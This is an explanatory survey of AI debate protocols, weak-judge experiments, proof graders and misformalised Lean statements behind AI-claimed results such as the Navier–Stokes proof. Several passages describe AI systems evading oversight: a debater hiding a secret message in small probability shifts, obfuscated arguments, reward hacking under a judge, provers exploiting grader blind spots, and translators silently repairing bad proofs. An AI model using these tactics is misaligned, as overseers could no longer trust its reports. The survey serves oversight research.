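A poll of 120 raters is too small to detect an error of one percentage point, so A can make many small errors without being caught. How much harm they do depends on the computation. Suppose it uses the answers to 1,000 questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes", and that raters would always answer "yes". If A puts each probability at 99.9% instead of 100%, the chance of an overall "yes" falls from 100% to about 37%. If the computation instead picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and outputs its answer, the same errors lower the chance of a "yes" by only 0.1 percentage points.

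Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most ε changes the probability of an overall "yes" by at most Kε. K is 1,000 in the first example and 1 in the second. For a majority vote over 1,000 questions, K is about 25 if raters are evenly split on every question and a little over 2 if 90% of them would say "yes" to each.

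To catch every error that matters, the judge has to estimate the disputed probability to within a fixed fraction of 1/K. This takes a number of answers proportional to K², regardless of the length T of the computation, so the protocol saves human effort if K is much smaller than √T. The evenly split majority vote is a borderline case because its K is about 0.8√T.

The constants are so large that, with K = 1, the protocol needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem is about how the required work grows, and a practical version would have to use a smaller, less precise sample. The protocol guarantees only that an honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, so reducing the error to 1% takes roughly 130 repetitions and a majority vote.

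The model allows raters to disagree but not to be wrong, because it counts whatever they tend to say as the truth. If 90% of them would overlook the same statistical flaw, an honest debater has to predict that they will overlook it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where judges answer some questions incorrectly.

### What the Lean proof certifies

The protocol has a correctness proof, checked in Lean, that covers judges that are not exact. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem". The proof shows that the honest side wins with the stated probability, whatever the other side does, provided the computation is K-Lipschitz.

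According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version leaves out memory use and counts only questions to the oracle as time. It also takes random numbers from outside, so it doesn't cover the step in which A and B produce them together. Some constants differ from those in the paper, which advises readers to trust the formal ones.

The kernel has confirmed only that the conclusion follows from the theorem's assumptions. The proof can't show that real raters behave like independent random draws, that K is small for any task people care about, or that training will produce debaters that play the honest strategy.

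### Flaws that nobody can find

The 2023 protocol requires A to write out its whole argument. In the original form of debate, A expands only the part that B challenges. The original form saves a lot of work, but it allows what Beth Barnes in 2020 called obfuscated arguments, in which both sides can tell there is a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and A claims that x is prime. A divides the numbers up to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A fast test shows B that x is not prime, so B knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to tell which one, B would have to factor x, and RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows how to do that for large numbers. B has to guess, and will probably guess wrong. Arguments like this, where the opponent knows there is an error but can't locate it, also appeared in experiments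 without anyone designing them.

In prover–estimator debate, first released in 2025, B assigns probabilities to A's subclaims and no longer has to find the flaw (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). A then picks one subclaim and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. A is rewarded if it is right about the direction and penalized if it is wrong. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

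In the example, B says that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that the ten claims can't all be true. A can't tell the ranges apart either. If A picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from a flaw it can't locate. A also misses a reward for agreeing with B, who correctly says that the main claim is false.

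This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose the main claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. B can still give each a 90% probability of being true and call the main claim false. Each figure is off by only ten points, so A gains little by disputing one. To rule this out, the protocol requires a stable argument. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion depends on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If it needs all of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

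An honest A may lose if its argument is unstable, but an unstable argument does not help a dishonest A win. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims.

The bound on B's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This is 128 for two subclaims and over 10 billion for ten, so A has to split each claim into very few parts. The proof shows that a good B exists for every strategy A might use, but it constructs B from the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The reward for honesty shrinks with every level of splitting, so with ρ = 4 and ten levels, training needs on the order of a million debates before the reward gives a useful signal.

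An earlier release of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the researchers later found and corrected it. A formal proof like the one for the 2023 protocol should expose such an error, because Lean would not accept an argument that used the faulty definition in place of the correct one.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Debater A splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. Debater B then either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case A loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

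Suppose A claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some assumption, and names 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so A has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If B picks one of the 66 at random, B has about a 26% chance of finding a lie. If A had named only 50 papers, a single lie could have changed the result. B would then have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let B reject the argument as too fragile.

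Fractional block sensitivity measures fragility and is equivalent to the ρ of the prover–estimator protocol. B can calculate it from how A's answers support the conclusion. B can use the same calculation to decide how often to pick each subclaim, so B never has to know which ones are false.

If A's claim is false and the debate has d levels, B catches A with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so over 300 debates B catches a false claim about 99% of the time. By comparison, checking everything would take 970,299 questions if A split every claim into 99 parts. The guarantee holds for each individual question and against any opponent. If A's claim is true, an honest A always wins, provided it can answer every subclaim and knows a way to split the problem that isn't fragile.

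Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. Even with an honest B, the number of questions has to grow like ρ^d. They assume that the person gives a fixed, correct answer to every question, so the protocol limits the judge's workload without guarding against the judge's mistakes.

A mathematical proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, so the protocol saves nothing on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for the rest. In the caffeine example, a kernel could check the statistical derivations, and people would judge only whether the studies were sound. A few errors would invalidate the derivations but not the evidence from the studies.

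### Correct verdicts with a hidden message

All these guarantees concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. In their example, A argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

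Holland and colleagues study this in the stochastic protocol. A has a secret bit, such as whether maintenance was to blame. It raises every probability it reports by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes, and lowers it by Δ if not. If Δ is small enough, B can't distinguish the shift from ordinary error, and A's chance of winning barely changes. But the recorded answers lean slightly in one direction. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in these answers grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reveals the secret.

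With the protocol's own constants and K = 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. With a cruder poll that failed to detect shifts of two percentage points, Δ²T would reach 1 after 2,500 steps.

As a remedy, they also let B challenge the average error over the last W steps. This can detect shifts that are smaller by a factor of √W, but the judge has to check more steps. A debater that always shifts its reports in the same direction then wins with probability at most 1/150, while one that doesn't shift them still wins with probability at least 3/5. A debater could probably evade this check by alternately shifting its reports up and down, which would keep the average error near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, and they did not test it on trained models.

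A prover has similar freedom with formal proofs, since most theorems have many valid proofs and it could choose among them to send a signal. But the kernel outputs only whether it accepts the proof, so the signal reaches only those who read the proof itself.

### When people carry out the checks badly

In *Doubly-Efficient Debate* and its successors, human answers define the truth, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who can get a check wrong. A single language model defends a claim, and the person runs a series of checks. The person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, in which case a false claim passes it with probability at most q. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a check done incorrectly, so it passes any one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

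Suppose q is 50% and c is 90%. A false claim then passes each check at most 55% of the time, so its chance of passing eight in a row is below 1%. A person who made no mistakes would need seven checks to reach that level. Mistakes hurt true claims more, because a single mistaken check can reject one. Even with a perfect language model, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after eight checks is only 43%.

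These bounds hold however the language model adapts its answers, but using them requires knowing q and c. For a random check against fixed records, q can be calculated. Nobody knows either number for a person judging one step of a persuasive argument. The paper cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges detected some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

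### Experiments with fallible judges

Theory can't determine how real judges behave, so researchers have tested them. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many versions, the judge can question the model.

In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that in consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks without hidden text, such as mathematics and coding, and found that debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge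 could not otherwise see.

Two later studies used human judges who began with their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models playing the part of such judges were right 78.5% of the time.

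In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, as topics. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no access to hidden documents, so their only advantage over the judges was that they knew more and argued better. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

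This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. There were two possible answers, and the study was designed so that about half the judges started with a false belief. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so even a debate that confused people into guessing would have raised its accuracy. The percentages fit 53 of 92 judges ending up with the right answer, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

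Results were mixed with language models as judges. Without any instruction about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### When a critic lowers false acceptance

A judge of a written proof can see all the evidence, so the most relevant experiments are those that hide none from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. A program could check every solution, so the researchers could measure the judge's mistakes exactly.

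The table's last column shows how much the judge's score rose compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
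| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic made the judge accept wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

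The second pair in the table has a wider gap in solve rates than the first but gained nothing, so a large gap in ability was not enough. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a benefit, the judge checked less after the critic spoke and treated the objection as one more opinion. This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

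A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Extra rounds may help more during training, when the models adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned to impersonate others and to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". With a weakened judge, letting the first debater answer the critic raised accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge reached without that answer.

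### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

A language model can also grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The proofs don't have to be formalised, so a grader can be used in fields for which Lean's library lacks even the basic definitions. But a grader makes mistakes, and accepting a wrong proof does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Elasky and colleagues note that a false acceptance during training teaches a model that flawed reasoning is good enough, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward.

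Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong proofs, and a prover that can't solve a problem submits 100 wrong attempts. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep this below 5%, the grader would have to accept at most about one wrong proof in 2,000. A sound kernel accepts no invalid proofs, so the number of attempts makes no difference.

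The grader's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it accepts wrong proofs for 2% of *problems*, whatever the proof looks like, then 100 attempts at one problem are no more likely to get a wrong proof accepted than one attempt. But the grader may miss one kind of mistake, such as a false lemma introduced with "it is well known that", which occurs in 2% of ordinary wrong proofs. A prover that discovers this can use it every time, and the grader will then accept nearly all of its wrong proofs. Training against the grader makes the discovery likely, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts. The 2% figure describes the wrong proofs used to test the grader, and a prover that searches for proofs the grader will accept soon stops producing proofs like those.

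Even without such a search, a grader's errors matter more on hard problems because fewer attempts are correct. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, then 100,000 attempts contain 100 correct proofs and 99,900 wrong ones. A grader that accepts every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones passes about 2,100 proofs, of which 95% are wrong.

A critic can reduce these numbers. If it halved the rate of false acceptance to 1%, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 independent attempts would fall from 87% to 63%. But if the critic overlooks the same kind of mistake as the grader, a prover that exploits that mistake will succeed as often as before. Critics also sometimes report flaws that don't exist. Li and colleagues describe DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from 2025, as using a debate-like training method in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.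 Elasky and colleagues measured gains in code and logic, so their results don't show whether critics help as much where no program can check the answer.

A developer who has both a grader and a kernel can use the grader to pick promising drafts, then have a prover formalise them. If the grader wrongly accepts a draft, the prover wastes some effort on formalisation, but the kernel still rejects the invalid proof.

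## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, which may differ from the question a mathematician or engineer had in mind. When the two differ, the statement is a misformalisation, and the kernel can correctly accept a proof that answers the wrong question. An opponent who has nothing to add about the proof may still have a useful objection to the statement.

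### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

According to the twin prime conjecture, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might formalise it in Lean as the claim that above every number N there are two different primes at most two apart:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧
      p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, pp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)
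  obtain ⟨q, hq, qq⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
  exact ⟨p, q, by omega, by omega, pp, qq,
    by omega, by omega⟩
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 9 is 0. The condition `p - q ≤ 2` therefore holds whenever p is smaller than q, however far apart they are. The proof picks any prime p above N and then any prime q above p, and the tactic `omega` does the arithmetic. For N = 100, the primes could be 101 and 1,009. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the proof shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which has been known since Euclid. If the author had written `p = q + 2` as the last condition, the statement would be the real conjecture and the proof would fail.

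Contradictory hypotheses have a similar effect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of research problems in Lean hosted by Google DeepMind, gives an example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true simply because there were none.

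### How often formal statements are wrong

The collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, and *Formal Conjectures* sorts these by where the error arose.

| Origin | Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean's syntax | 9 | a misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Lean's types and operations | 103 | subtraction that stops at zero |
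| Translation | misstating the source | 140 | a missing hypothesis |
| Source leaves something out | unstated convention | 23 | "for large enough N" |
| Source is wrong | error in repeating a problem | 15 | "exactly" in place of "at most" |
| Source is wrong | mathematical mistake | 1 | a missing upper limit |

About 87% of these errors came from translation. The other 39 came from the wording of the original problems, so even a perfect translator would have reproduced them.

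These are only the errors that somebody noticed. An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements found that at least 14 did not match their source, even though experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a prover could have received credit for an easier theorem. The sample included no open conjectures, and about a third of it was simple test statements. The error rate for open conjectures may well be higher, since nobody has yet written the proofs that would expose their errors.

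Even if only 3% of formal statements are wrong, they can account for most of the accepted proofs, because provers find the accidentally easy statements first. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open conjectures, 30 of which are much easier than intended. If a prover solves 80% of those and 1% of the others, it produces about 34 accepted proofs, and 24 of them (71%) prove something other than what was intended. If it solves 10% of the others, the share falls to about 20%.

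*Formal Conjectures* reports that when its maintainers run provers such as AlphaProof across the collection and inspect the results, they mainly find misformalisations. Someone therefore has to inspect every claimed solution of an open conjecture before the collection lists it as solved. The share of genuine solutions may be rising, because 13 of a fixed random sample of 100 open conjectures have since received formal proofs.

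Although wrong translations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, they matter once somebody announces that an AI system has solved a named problem.

### Easier versions of Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a website now collects. Many are short and sound simple, so they have become a favourite target for AI provers. Some are loosely worded, and the provers' work has repeatedly revealed this.

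In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had solved problem 728. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be larger than a given fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. Read literally, the problem has an easy answer. If a = n and b is very large, both products equal n! × b!, so the first divides the second. The corrected version also requires a + b to exceed n by less than a slightly larger multiple of log n, which rules out the easy answer except when n is small.

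According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording was vague at the time, and it wasn't clear whether Aristotle had solved the version Erdős intended. The write-up still concludes that Aristotle fully resolved the problem, and calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The kernel had confirmed only that Aristotle's proof was valid for the version in the file.

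Problem 124 had the opposite fault. Its formal statement included an unintended hypothesis, which could have made the problem easier. Aristotle's proof did not use the hypothesis, so the proof also works without it. This kind of error is easy to test for by deleting the hypothesis and running the kernel again.

Problem 918 asks whether an infinite graph can need a very large infinite number of colours while every smaller infinite part of it needs only countably many, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. One of Erdős's papers has "at most countably many", but another omits "at most". Under the second wording the condition fails, because removing all the lines between a part's points leaves a part that needs only one colour. AlphaProof also found a trivial solution under a stricter reading, which allows only parts that keep all the lines between their points, and the maintainers corrected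 their draft.

Formalising a problem sometimes improves the original statement. Problem 978 was originally to determine whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts at formalisation, the problem gained a hypothesis that excludes this case, along with two conditions on k.

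### Who chooses the statement

An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can make its task easier, whether by accident or because training rewarded it for finishing. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports that a system called AxiomProver was given a description of the conjecture in ordinary language and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. It returned one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. Lean's kernel can check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches the conjecture.

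It is safer if someone else fixes the statement in advance. *Formal Conjectures* lists two recent results that people confirmed with formal proofs of statements already in the collection. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. The other settles the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere. The statements could still have been wrong, but nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proofs.

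### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Its official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down under a smooth external force.

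OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an unreleased system had proved statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. The system's agents found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalised it in Lean in another 17.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the formal statement in the collection rather than writing its own, and changed only technical details such as notation. This removes the most obvious worry, that the AI system had proved something easier. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct.

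The kernel could not determine whether the official statements capture the question people care about most. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to find out whether a flow can break down with no external force, and statements C and D leave that open. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a flow can break down this way. In the following days, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that nobody outside their team had yet confirmed that their formal statement matched the real problem. The team also had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

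The Lean proof also does not certify the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of its input. The bound uses four more derivatives of the input than of the solution. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so the theorem is weaker. In another place, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

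These mismatches don't weaken the final theorem. The kernel checked the whole formal proof, so the bound with five derivatives must have been strong enough for it. But the mismatches do remove a reason to trust the written argument, which might contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it contains one. Hansen thinks that the Lean code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reported.

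For example, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). If a translator succeeds whenever Lean accepts its output, it has an incentive to repair a bad argument without mentioning it.

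They also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, so a careful reader may still be able to settle what a particular theorem means.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. It takes a more favourable view, treating the formal proof rather than the prose as the guarantee that an AI-discovered argument is correct. This is compatible with the criticism, because a reader who only needs the theorem can rely on the formal proof, while one who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately.

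Official acceptance will take longer. The Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

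About 42% of the main results in this work have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found them.

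A kernel would reject a formal proof that depended on a sign error, but it would accept one whose statement contained a wrong hypothesis, if the proof used the same hypothesis. The revisions include both kinds of mistake, so formalizing more proofs would prevent the first kind but might not prevent the second.

By late November, experts were still divided. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which were the majority. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

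Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If it did pose them, misformalisation is harder to detect in those cases, because a reader cannot compare the formal statement with an independent version, such as what Erdős wrote for an Erdős problem. The reader can ask only whether the theorem is interesting as it stands.

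### Objections that a kernel can check

Suppose A proposes a formal statement and B thinks it doesn't say what was meant. Many objections of this kind can be written as short formal proofs, which the kernel can check before anyone spends time on them. A and B could also argue in ordinary language before a person, but that person may judge wrongly.

For example, B might object to the condition in the twin prime statement by isolating it as a definition and testing it on two numbers:

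```
def Nearby (p q : ℕ) : Prop := p - q ≤ 2

example : Nearby 3 9 ∧ ¬ Nearby 9 3 := by
  unfold Nearby; decide
```

The kernel confirms that 3 is "nearby" 9 but 9 is not nearby 3. Anyone can see that this is wrong, even without knowing how Lean subtracts. B can use at least four kinds of objection:

| Objection | What B submits | Example | When it may not be a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses contradict each other | a proof of "false" from them | polynomials with odd coefficients | the author is proving that no such object exists |
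| The goal is trivial | a short proof of it | a = n in problem 728 | the problem really is easy |
| An expected consequence fails | a counterexample | 3 and 9 above | the expectation was wrong |
| Two formalisations differ | a case that fits only one | `p - q ≤ 2` and `p = q + 2`, for 3 and 9 | one author wanted a more general version |

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* already use the third kind. They add test statements that should follow from a new definition, and the collection now has 2,144 such tests. If a prover can disprove a test, the definition or the test is wrong. For the first two kinds, the maintainers run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them.

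The fourth kind works well for definitions but badly for whole conjectures. To prove that the two versions of the twin prime conjecture differ in truth value, B would have to prove one and refute the other. The flawed version is true, so B would have to refute the twin prime conjecture itself.

A proof that two statements are equivalent is weak evidence, too, that they mean the same thing. In standard logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so if the twin prime conjecture is true, it is equivalent to the flawed version and to 1 + 1 = 2. A reviewer should therefore compare the definitions inside the statements, case by case, and treat a proof of equivalence as reassuring only if it follows directly from those definitions.

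B can also object to a translation without finding a logical error. To challenge OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, B could name one lemma and the Lean theorem that was supposed to match it. The judge would then compare two short passages instead of reading 166 pages and a large body of code. The kernel can't make this comparison because the lemma is in ordinary language, but the task is now small enough for an expert.

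Bastounis and colleagues used an AI critic in roughly this way. For each of the two mismatches, they told GPT-6 Astra which part of the proof concerned them and what they suspected, then asked for discrepancies. In about three minutes, the model returned page references, line numbers and an explanation of the difference. The researchers describe checking such examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. Because the model had these hints, the results show that a model can document a suspected mismatch, but give little information about how often it would find one unaided or raise a false alarm.

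### What a person has to decide

The kernel can confirm that a consequence follows from a statement, but someone has to decide whether the author intended that consequence. In the example above, the kernel's rules don't require "nearby" to work in both directions. Lean's subtraction also works as designed, and for some definitions it is what an author wants.

A formal statement has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can review them all. B can search for one that looks wrong, prove that it follows from the statement, and ask a person whether it was intended. Answering that question is usually much easier than judging whether the whole statement is right. A single unintended consequence is enough to reject the statement, so B doesn't need to give a complete account of what the author meant.

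The rules should reward B only for objections that a person upholds. If B earned a reward for every fact the kernel accepted, it could submit endless true but irrelevant consequences. If B finds nothing, the statement may still be wrong, because B may have missed the fault or not recognised it as one. A draft in which a strong critic has found no fault is more trustworthy than one that nobody has challenged, but it still hasn't been proven to say what was meant.

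This division of labour has already been used for a very large proof. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The kernel could check the proof, but people had to check that the formalisation, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the problem. Five outside physicists did this. In November they said they were satisfied but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

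### Specifications for software and AI systems

A software specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. Suppose a developer specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. B can submit that program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the developer will see at once that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

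*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The appeal is that the proof covers every situation the world model allows, not just those somebody tested.

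Critics reply that this moves most of the difficulty into the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that for many of the most serious threats nobody has a model accurate enough for a proof to establish much about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. The two sides disagree largely about how good such models can become, and for which tasks.

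The example of an AI system that controls a pressure tank in a chemical plant shows what an opponent could and could not contribute. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. In the world model, a relief valve always opens within one second.

- If the model also implies that the valve sometimes takes two seconds, B can prove a contradiction. Any controller would count as safe under such a model, and the kernel can confirm the fault.
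- B can submit a controller that keeps the tank empty. It meets the specification, but the plant produces nothing. The kernel confirms that the controller qualifies, and the operators decide what else they want.
- If the real valve sticks in cold weather, the model may be perfectly consistent and still wrong. B can prove that safety depends on the one-second assumption, which tells the operators what to measure, but only a test of the valve can show whether it holds.
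- The people who live nearby may think that 10 bar is too high. They and the operators disagree about acceptable risk, and no proof can settle that.

The author of a mathematical definition can often say at once whether a consequence was intended, but answering the same question about the plant may take an experiment or a public decision. An opponent helps in both settings because it can direct attention to the assumption that matters most. It helps less when the danger comes from something neither side thought to include in the model.

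The 291 corrected statements in *Formal Conjectures* would make a good test of how much critics help. A developer could give reviewers a mix of faulty and corrected versions, with and without an AI critic's objections, and count the errors they catch and the correct statements they wrongly reject. Because the corrections are public, a model may already have seen them, so a fair test would also need new errors. The test would still cover only mathematical statements, where reviewers can usually look up what the author meant.

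## Whether the checker itself can be trusted

The argument that a single submitted proof settles a question assumes that the checker accepts no invalid proof. But real checkers are programs, and programs have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that has to work correctly for its verdicts to be reliable. The de Bruijn criterion keeps tactics and AI provers outside the trusted base, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. But a verdict depends on more than the kernel:

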